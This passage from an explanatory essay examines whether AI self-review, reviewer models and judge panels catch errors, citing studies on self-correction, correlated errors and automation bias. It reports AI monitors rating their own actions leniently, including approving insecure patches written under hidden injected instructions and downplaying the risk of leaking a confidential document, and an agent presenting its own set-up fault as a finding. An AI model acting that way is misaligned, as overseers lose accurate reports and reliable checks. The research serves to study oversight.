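Review helps only if (1 − a)c is larger than a·s, so c/s must exceed a/(1 − a). For a model that is right 80% of the time, c must be more than four times s. For one that is right 95% of the time, it must be more than nineteen times s, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. The review that lifted the first model from 80% to 82% would lower the second from 95% to about 92%. A better model probably also spoils fewer answers, but a company that upgrades its model and keeps the old review step should measure c and s again.

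Repeating the review doesn't help for long. If c and s stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach c/(c + s) regardless of where it started. That limit is 86% in the good case above and 75% in the bad one. In practice c probably falls after the first round, since most of the remaining errors are ones the model has already accepted.

The change in accuracy also doesn't show how much the review altered. A rise from 80% to 82% could come from correcting 30% of errors (c) and spoiling 5% of right answers (s), or from correcting 10% and spoiling none. In the first case, 180 of every 1,000 answers reach the physician with errors, and the review created 40 of those errors. The tester can measure c with the seeded errors but needs the unaltered reports to measure s. The company can also limit the damage by having the model list its doubts without changing the draft. A mistaken doubt then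 only takes up some of the physician's time, provided she settles it by opening the hospital letter.

When estimating the combined protection from several checks, it is simplest to treat the model and its self-review as one system and measure the error rate of the reviewed output. That rate already includes the errors the model makes and then misses in review.

### What the early studies found

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 review their own answers to school arithmetic, common-sense questions and questions that require combining several facts. Without outside help, the models' answers didn't improve, and some got worse. Developers had good reason to hope that self-review would work, since recognising a mistake often seems easier than avoiding it.

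Other researchers had reported large gains from self-correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, examined why the results differed and found that many of the successful experiments were unrealistic or unfair. Some used the known right answers during correction. A model told which of its answers are wrong leaves the right ones alone, so s drops to zero and the review can only help. Nobody has that information in real use. Other experiments began with a weaker first answer than the model could have given, for example by letting it search the web only when correcting. The gain then came partly from the search, which the model could have done before answering.

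With those experiments set aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a model can correct itself in general tasks when it has only a prompt and its own feedback. The weak point was the feedback, meaning the step in which the model has to identify what is wrong. They found three exceptions:

- Self-correction works when the model gets reliable feedback from outside, for instance by running the code it wrote.
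- It works after large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), in this case on examples of correction.
- It works in a few tasks that suit it unusually well, such as questions whose answer is a list that the model can check item by item.

They also found that few experiments had compared self-correction with strong alternatives. A company could instead spend the same money having the model answer a question several times and taking the most common answer, and it was unclear which method would do better.

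The survey covers work up to May 2024, before reasoning models came into wide use. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. Developers train it by rewarding correct final answers, and during that training it learns to recheck its steps and backtrack. This is the second exception on a very large scale, so the early negative results don't describe current models well. But a reasoning model does much of its correcting before it gives an answer. That leaves fewer errors for a separate review step to find, and the model has already missed those once, so the review probably helps less than it did in 2023.

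### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but didn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by using the same question and the same error, worded identically, in two conditions. In one, the error appears in the user's message, and the model replies. In the other, Tsui inserts the error into the model's own unfinished answer and lets the model continue. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own answer, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

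In a trivial example, the model politely corrects a user who says that 1 + 1 = 3, but ends its turn without correcting the same error in its own answer.

Tsui measured the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, and in 28% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with an error planted in the working, and 448 harder problems with actual errors by language models. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. For two of Anthropic's older closed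 models, it was 52.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 41.4% (Claude Sonnet 4).

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "Wait" doesn't indicate where the error is or whether there is one, so the models must already have been able to recognise the error but didn't look for it in their own text. In the main test nobody had asked them to look, unlike in an ordinary self-review, where the request is explicit.

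Every test item contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't measure how "Wait" affects right answers. A prompt that makes a model doubt everything would score very well on it but might still raise s enough to lower accuracy in use.

Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for models leave out false starts. In five common datasets of such examples, the typical answer contained no word like "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two large datasets of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 of these reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. The test was mathematical and nearly all the examples were about other subjects, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

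Reasoning models had a small blind spot for errors in their own text, and some did slightly better on these than on errors in the user's text. Qwen3-32B is an open model that can run with or without its reasoning mode. When its answer already contained an error, it reached the right result in 4.5% of cases without reasoning, 79% with "Wait" added and 89% in reasoning mode.

Tsui also looked for the mechanism in two small models, recording their internal activity at the end of an error when it was the model's own and when it was in a user's message, then averaging the difference. Subtracting that difference while a model processed its own error made the activity more like that for a user's message and led the model to correct more errors. A random change of the same size mostly had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

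The 64.5% comes from the main test, in which Tsui planted the errors. Many were errors the model would never have made, so the figure doesn't measure the share of its own mistakes that a model could fix if it tried. A smaller test used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, or about 9 to 22 out of 200.

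Tsui treats this range as a minimum, because the models may have had the knowledge to catch other errors that they missed. Even so, it supports a very different conclusion from the headline figure. Models often miss planted errors that they could easily recognise, but they fail to recognise most of their own errors even when those errors are presented as someone else's.

### Leniency towards an action just taken

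Developers increasingly have a model monitor its own actions. A coding agent may write a change to a program (a patch) and then decide whether it is safe to merge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in this role by having them rate the same action in different positions. In the baseline format, the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appears as something the model did earlier in the same conversation, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produces the action and rates it in one reply.

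Khullar and colleagues measured how well the monitor's ratings separated working patches from broken ones on a set of real programming problems, where automated tests established which patches worked. In a new conversation, the monitor rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn and 89% when it was in the same turn. The drop came mostly from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones.

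The effect on decisions can be larger. In another test, a program's files contained hidden comments instructing the model to write insecure code. Khullar and colleagues kept only the patches in which the model had followed those instructions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of forwarding a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just forwarded the document itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

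Telling the model who had written a patch made little difference. Ratings moved by at most about half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. Where an action appeared in the conversation mattered far more, especially when the model really had produced it. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patches into the conversation as though the monitor had written them, the score stayed at 0.99 in both self-review formats. But the effect wasn't limited to a model's own output, since some computer-use scenarios written by the researchers also got milder ratings in those formats.

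This pattern rules out two simple explanations: that the self-review formats invite generous marks, which would also benefit other people's patches, and that the model likes its own coding style, which would also affect its marks for the same text in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues think that the model recognises its answer in some way and that having produced it acts like a commitment, much as people defend choices they have already made, but they leave the mechanism open. Giving one of the models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias, so learning to recheck its working during reasoning training doesn't seem to teach a model to mark its finished work strictly.

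The finding suggests that a tester who plants errors in a report and shows it to the model as its own work may overestimate how well the model reviews itself, because the model didn't write those errors and may be less lenient towards them. If the drug maker used such a test to decide that any report rated below 7 goes to a senior physician, reports containing the model's real errors could be rated 7 or higher and skip the extra review. To measure self-review properly, the tester needs to use errors that the model made by itself and ask for the review in the conversation where it made them.

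Khullar and colleagues used short tests with simple prompts, and they warn that models could behave differently in long sessions with many actions. They also say the failure is fairly easy to avoid, because a developer can copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there.

### Review in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this remedy on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces in Korean, ten each of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each piece. The same model then reviewed them in four ways: in the original session, in the original session a second time, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the finished piece. Song ran each review three times and scored it with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of the reviewer's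 findings that matched a planted error.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished piece only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). It was not clearly better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26), and it found slightly fewer errors. So these results favour a new session when a company wants a second review, but they don't show that a new session is better for the first.

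The first version of Song's paper made a stronger claim. Song withdrew part of it after an audit found that most of the text recorded for one run also appeared in the script that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced it. Without that run, the advantage over a single self-review was no longer significant. The new session's scores also varied a great deal, from 37% in the first run to 25% in the second and 24% in the third. The original sessions answered in Korean and the new ones in English, and Song can't tell which side this favoured.

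One likely reason that Song found a modest effect, where Khullar and colleagues found a large one, is that Song's errors were planted. Models are most lenient towards text they have just produced, which the planted errors were not, so a new session had less leniency to remove. The tasks also differed, since Khullar and colleagues asked whether a patch was good, while Song's reviewers had to find and describe five particular faults.

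Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors. The single review in the original session missed 72% and the review in a new session missed 73%, but Song doesn't report how many errors both missed. Running both would leave about 52% of the errors if their misses were independent, but 72% if they missed the same ones.

### Preferring its own work

Leniency matters even more when a model chooses between its own work and someone else's, because the other work may be better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a model favours its own output, a company that asks it to choose between its draft and a physician's could end up with the worse report.

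More capable models may still be biased towards their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more advanced models were no less biased in this way and could be more so.

A model may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, rather than because it favours its own work. A tester can check by replacing that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the model chooses the replacement just as often, it is confused about the question. If it chooses its own answer more often, the difference is a preference for its own work.

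A model may also have the wrong standard for good work. It then uses that standard both to write and to review, so a new session would agree with the old one even if it weren't told who wrote the work.

### Leniency and missing knowledge

A fresh session can make a model less lenient toward its own work, because it removes the conversation in which the model committed to its answer. But it can't supply a fact the model never learned. If the model never learned that a certain drug can damage the liver after months of use, ten new sessions will lack that fact too, and their agreement is no evidence that the drug is harmless. A reviewer model from another developer might have learned it, depending on how much the two models' errors overlap.

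Song's own paper gives an example. A new session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that didn't match the tables. A later session, which Song asked to verify the references, found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries, as well as three missing references. The earlier review had checked the numbers and the argument but not whether the authors existed. After both reviews, the published version still attributed two figures to Tsui that aren't in Tsui's paper. Song found that error only when checking every citation against its source.

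The drug maker can find out which failure it has by giving the model the same real errors under different conditions. Suppose it has 100 errors that later diagnoses exposed, together with the saved conversations in which the model made them. The numbers here are invented:

| What the reviewing model has | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| The original conversation | 15 |
| A fresh session with the same documents and instructions | 24 |
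| The same, without the coding manual | 38 |
| The same, with access to a drug reference and the full laboratory record | 65 |

With the conversation removed, the model catches 9 more errors, roughly the number it had missed through leniency. Removing the manual adds 14, and providing new information adds 27. The model still misses 35, which need some other check. The tester should run each condition several times, because a model can catch an error on one attempt and miss it on the next, and Song's results show how large that variation can be. She should also include correct reports, since a model without the manual may start to spoil them.

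The fresh session in this test keeps the hospital's documents, whereas Song's reviewer had only the finished piece. The finished piece is enough to find a contradiction or a bug, but not to discover that a report has left something out. In the liver case, a new session with only the one-page report would be free of the old conversation but would know less than the model that wrote the report. The report gives a familiar explanation and doesn't mention that the patient had stopped drinking.

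### When self-review adds information

Self-review is most useful when the model runs a check whose result doesn't depend on its own judgment. It can run the code, recalculate a dose with a calculator, submit a proof to a proof checker or open the document that a sentence cites. This was the clearest exception Kamoi and colleagues found, and it improves both rates. A failed test points to an error the model would have missed, which raises c, and a passed test gives it a reason to keep a right answer, which lowers s. If such a review corrected half the errors and spoiled 1% of the right answers, the model that began at 80% would end at 89%.

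The model still chooses what to run and interprets the result. If it misunderstood the task, it can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and its faulty program will pass. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the coding agents that computed the wrong kind of circle would probably have written tests that expected the wrong radius. This is less of a problem when someone else writes the tests, or when a person who knows the program's purpose writes them before the program is written.

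A model can misinterpret the results of its own experiment, even when they give it new information. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, without considering that its own set-up might be the cause. A reviewer who saw only the written finding would have had little reason to doubt it. Raising the limit and running the experiment again would have revealed the fault.

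The way a company words a lookup also matters. Suppose the drug maker requires the model to support every statement with a quotation from the hospital letter, and a simple program confirms that the quotation is there. This would catch invented facts but not the error in the liver case, because the sentence about heavy drinking really is on page one. An instruction to find the most recent statement about the patient's drinking would send the model to page four. To write that instruction, somebody at the company has to know already that old habits in a patient's history often cause errors.

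## Adding a second model as reviewer

A reviewer model from another developer might supply facts that self-review can't, provided it doesn't have the same gaps. Researchers have tested hundreds of models and found that the blind spots of models from different companies overlap a lot, contrary to what system designers often assume.

### How alike the errors of different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where questions have four options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some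 agreement above chance is to be expected, since many questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They matter most when a company has the second model answer the same question and then compares the two answers. Suppose both models are wrong on the same 10% of questions. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the comparison misses errors on 6% of all questions. On the other 4%, the answers differ, so someone can investigate.

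Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict error agreement. On Helm, error agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer, and about 13 points higher when each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer nearly 7 and a shared architecture nearly 8.

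Together, the features explained 34% of the variation in overlap between pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 61% on Helm, so a company can't work out the overlap from the models' specifications. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

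Plain agreement rates are a poor measure of this overlap, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy with a measure they call CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. With four options, they also pick the same wrong answer on 0.3%, so their chance agreement is 81.3%. If two real models with those accuracies agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is 0.46. Two models that are each right half the time have a chance agreement of 33%, so they need to agree on only 64% of questions to reach the same similarity. The full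 measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so a narrow difference in preference doesn't count as a complete disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy but was only slightly higher on hard questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models available in early 2025, and the cause is still unclear.

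If the trend holds, an upgrade can lower two checks' miss rates while raising the correlation between their misses. Suppose both miss rates fall from 20% to 10% while ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The joint miss rate falls from 8.8% to 5.5%, so the upgrade is still worth having. But the second check now catches 45% of the errors the first one misses, down from 56%.

Similarity also affects how models mark each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%).

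Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They underrated stronger models, because they rejected right answers they didn't know. A company that has a small, cheap model review a stronger one should therefore expect false alarms as well as missed errors.

### A different family or a lower miss rate

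Gorbett and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a reviewer should come from another family (a developer's line of related models). They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, on five datasets ranging from simple facts to film reviews. To compare families, they used probes, simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true and false claims, and the logistic probe fits a logistic regression.

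| Probe | ρ, same family | ρ, different families | Joint miss rate, same family | Joint miss rate, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Changing the family lowered the correlation with both probes, but the joint miss rate fell by less than a point with one and rose by half a point with the other. The formula for two checks explains why the benefit is so small:

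| Miss rates of the two checks | ρ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% and 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |
| 15% and 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

In the top row, 4 of the 9.8 percentage points would remain even if the errors were independent. Switching to a reviewer from another model family reduces only the other 5.8 points, by about a quarter, while lowering the reviewer's miss rate reduces both parts. A company whose existing check misses 20% of errors would therefore gain about as much from a same-family reviewer that misses 15% as from a different-family reviewer that misses 20%. To reach the 6.8% in the bottom row by lowering the correlation alone, the company would have to halve ρ to 0.18.

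Two of the five families contain only one model each. These two models are less accurate than average and appear only in cross-family pairs, which makes the comparison with same-family pairs uneven. Without them, the two groups had nearly the same average accuracy. The joint miss rate was still 0.9 points lower for cross-family pairs with the mass-mean probe, but there was no difference with the logistic probe. Among models of similar size, the drop in correlation was no longer statistically significant, although few such pairs were left.

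Joint miss rates varied much more among individual pairs than among families. They ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a company will learn more by testing three candidate reviewers than by choosing one by brand.

The comparison between probes and text answers also shows the importance of accuracy, because the probes did better almost entirely by making fewer errors. After Gorbett and colleagues matched how often the two methods accepted a claim, the joint miss rate was 13.3% for text answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. Independent errors alone would have produced rates of 9.3% and 5.4%, and correlation added 4.0 and 3.7 percentage points.

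On average, the second model caught about 40% of the errors that the more accurate one missed. An independent check with a 20% miss rate would catch 80% of them. The second model may catch less than 40% when it reviews the first model's drafts, because the models in this test judged claims that neither had written. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's text.

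A reviewer that works differently might seem more promising than another chatbot. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. The study compared them with recent language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that people had also made about essays, chatbot replies and other texts.

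The next test used Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded scales. The three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated 95% of Jev's errors and 80% of the Decider's.

Some of these errors are debatable. Jev made 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of them. The raters may also have followed marking conventions that nobody gave the models. But if a company wants its reviewer to apply the human standard, the reviewer still misses an error whenever both models depart from that standard in the same way, whatever the cause.

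The result also limits a popular way to save money, in which a cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better model. In most of the tests, Rao and Callison-Burch could match the best language model this way for less than half its cost. When the second model was one of the cheaper language models, no arrangement beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. The better model never receives the cases that the cheap model gets confidently wrong, and it would have repeated most of those errors anyway.

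### What a larger panel adds

If one reviewer misses many errors, a company might add several more and let them vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes a test of this with models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct.

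The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The first five were equivalent to 1.96, so the last four added only 0.22. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel, with 84.2% against 77.7% on one and 91.2% against 88.7% on the other.

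Using judges from different model families again helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 because their errors became more alike.

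Item difficulty explained little of the overlap in the judges' errors. If the judges had voted independently with the same individual error rates, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Adjusting for item difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap between that figure and the panel's actual accuracy. Even on the easiest items, where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the effective number of votes was only 2.67.

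The company could send a case to a person whenever any judge disagrees, instead of relying on a majority vote. The majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of those. The rule would therefore have flagged the other 251 errors, but a person would have had to review 681 pairs, more than two thirds of the total. The 29 missed errors were 9% of the unanimous verdicts. If the judges had been independent, only about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would have been wrong.

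Adding many more judges changes little. Li used 32 models as judges on three tasks from the same collection. When each verdict was counted as right or wrong, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than the panel of nine. This result depends on the measure, as the earlier comparison with human annotators showed.

Choosing the members more carefully helped more. Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and effective size, measured by how varied the judges' errors were, by 25% to 56%. The removed models ranked among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels improved because the strong models they lost had made many of the same errors as other members. A search through thousands of possible panels can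 also pick one that scored well by luck, so a company that does this should retest its chosen panel on new cases.

### When redundancy pays

A second check can catch many errors even if its misses are correlated with those of the first. In the example above, with two 20% miss rates and a ρ of 0.36, adding the second check cuts the share of errors that get through from 20% to 9.8%. The share would be 4% if the misses were independent, but a company that can roughly halve it for a few cents per report should probably do so.

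Redundancy also protects a company that doesn't know which of its models is bad. In the coding-agent experiment by Ron and colleagues, one of the 48 programs accounted for 56% of single-program failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173 failures instead of 387, not far above the 131 of the voting trios, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that one program. It had passed the same entrance test as the other 47, so a company that picked it at random would have had no warning.

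Of the 17,296 possible trios, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. In 10,296 trios, at least two programs were flawless and would outvote a faulty third. The other 7,000 had at least two faulty programs. In 1,548 of these, or 22%, no two programs ever failed on the same input, so voting hid every failure. In the rest, at least two programs did so at least once, as many did when they computed the wrong kind of circle.

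*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. After removing programs that failed a few basic tests, the researchers had sets of three or five programs vote, and counted a set as correct only if the majority passed every remaining test. On average, single programs solved 88% of the problems, sets of three 90% and sets of five 91%.

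These gains were about 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all the programs in a set came from the same model, the figure fell to 27% for sets of three and 24% for sets of five. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped.

This is compatible with the finding that families matter little, because the two studies made different comparisons. Nogueira and colleagues compared several programs from one model with programs from different models, while Gorbett and colleagues always paired two different models and asked whether they should come from different families. The results suggest that replacing a second run of the same model with a different model is well worth doing, but that requiring a different developer adds much less.

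Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, the reverse of the trend in the multiple-choice tests. Weaker models often made the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models wrote none. So as models become more capable, their errors may overlap more on some tasks and less on others. None of the twelve models tested was among the largest available, so the pattern could differ for those.

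The programs' failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. Part of this increase may come from the measure, because its score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. There were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

No combination of models beat the best single model. Sets that mixed the strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97% of the problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Voting helps most when the models are about equally good and make some errors that the others don't. When one model is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it when it is right. But a company needs problems with known answers to find out which model is best, and without them, voting at least avoids relying on the worst model alone.

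In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), one panel did prove more accurate than any of its members. It had 21 judges, made by giving seven models three prompts each. For 12,726 computer-generated product descriptions at Amazon, the judges decided whether the text supported a stated detail, such as a silver finish, contradicted it or didn't mention it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, the majority matched the reference answers 95.0% of the time. A panel of three different models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, and a panel of one model with three prompts scored 89.9%.

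However, the reference answers favour the panel. Each description came with a label from the program that generated it, and an expert settled only the 11% of cases in which the panel disagreed with that label. In the other 89%, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the answer that the panel and the label shared, so the panel was always scored as right and any dissenting judge as wrong. When an expert audited 400 of these accepted answers, 12 were wrong. If the same error rate holds for all the accepted answers, the panel's accuracy would fall to about 93%, and some of the dissenting judges would be right. The panel's lead over its best member may therefore be smaller than it looks, or may not exist.

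Scarinci and colleagues estimate that the procedure as a whole still raised the share of correct labels from 90.5% to 97.9%, at about two cents per product plus the expert's time on one case in nine. It probably worked because the two sources had different information. The original label recorded what the program was supposed to write, and the judges read what it had written.

Unanimity was also a stronger sign of a correct answer here. The expert found no errors in 100 unanimous cases, although that sample can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. The product text usually contained the answers, whereas human readers often disagreed about the sentence pairs. Drug safety reports contain both kinds of question. The date a patient stopped taking a drug is in the records, but the cause of a liver injury can be a matter of judgment, so the company should test the panel separately on each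 kind.

### Choosing a reviewer model

The figure to ask for is how many of the errors that the existing checks miss the new reviewer would catch. Suppose the drug maker has 400 errors from past reports, and its existing checks miss 240 of them. It tries two reviewer models on all 400 and on a set of correct reports:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, out of all 400 | 120 | 152 |
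| Errors missed, out of the 240 that the existing checks miss | 108 | 88 |
| False alarms per 1,000 correct reports | 40 | 60 |

Reviewer A has the lower miss rate, 30% against 38%, but Reviewer B would let 20 fewer errors through because its misses are almost independent of those of the existing checks (ρ is about −0.03, compared with 0.40 for A). In the studies above, the average correlation between two language models was well above zero, so the company shouldn't believe it has found a reviewer like B until it has seen the counts.

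The errors should come from the writing model itself, as in a test of self-review. A vendor's benchmark score measures only how well the reviewer answers someone else's questions. The company also has to decide whether B's extra false alarms are worth the errors it catches. If 50 reports in 1,000 contain an error, B would raise about 57 false alarms on the other 950, and the physician would have to deal with all of them.

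The company should test three alternatives on the same errors: a more accurate reviewer from the writing model's family, a reviewer of similar accuracy from a different family, and the best available model doing the whole job alone. If the model working alone lets through no more errors than the writer and reviewer together, the reviewer isn't worth adding. For a panel of reviewers, the vendor should also show which errors each one catches that the others miss, and how many cases would go to a person if a single objection could stop a report.

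A buyer can't tell much from the vendor's name about how a model learned to judge. Perplexity's Decider is a further-trained version of an open Qwen model, and its published training code uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples. Rao and Callison-Burch name shared training material as one possible source of the errors the Decider shares with other judges. A buyer should ask which model a reviewer started from and which models produced or labelled its training data. Many developers won't answer fully, and the answer may change with the next version, so the company should rerun the 400 errors whenever either model changes.

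## Judging what human users will catch

The drug maker's physician reads every report, including those in which a reviewer model finds no errors. She learned medicine from teachers and patients, so her mistakes probably differ from a model's. But she might still make the same mistake on her own, because the case is hard or because her textbooks were also in the model's training data. She might also accept the model's wrong answer because she saw it first, even though she would have got the case right alone. Hiding the model's answer from her would prevent only this second kind of mistake.

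### Separating shared mistakes from copied ones

A tester can tell the two apart in the same way as for checks A and B, by hiding the earlier verdict from some of the physicians. Half of them, chosen at random, judge past cases from the source documents alone, and the other half get the same documents but see the model's report first. The cases include some that the model got right and some that it got wrong. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

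| Share of cases that physicians get wrong | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 12% | 30% |
| Seeing the model's report first | 5% | 60% |

Physicians working alone are wrong on 30% of the cases that the model got wrong, but on only 12% of the others, so their errors overlap with the model's even before they see its report. Seeing the report raises their error rate on the cases the model got wrong from 30% to 60%.

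Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases. Physicians who see its report first are then wrong in 10.5% of cases, compared with 13.8% for those working alone, so the report makes them more accurate on average. But the share of cases in which both the model and the physician are wrong doubles from 3% to 6%. An experiment that measured only average accuracy would not show that the physicians had become a worse check on the model.

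In another version of this test, each person judges a case, sees more information and judges it again. This requires fewer people because each person's first answer serves as the baseline. *First Impressions* (2026), which studies how AI summaries affect online shoppers, bases its design on earlier experiments of this kind. However, people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already written down, so this version could understate how much the report influences a physician who normally sees it before judging the case.

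*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast-screening examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the prompts. People could therefore see most of these cancers, but the miss rate more than doubled with the prompts. The size of the effect is uncertain, because there were only ten readers and the researchers deliberately chose a set of images with many AI errors.

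### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias first attracted attention in aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, people who relied on it often missed the event (an error of omission), and they did worse at monitoring than people without a computer. They also made errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that worked perfectly.

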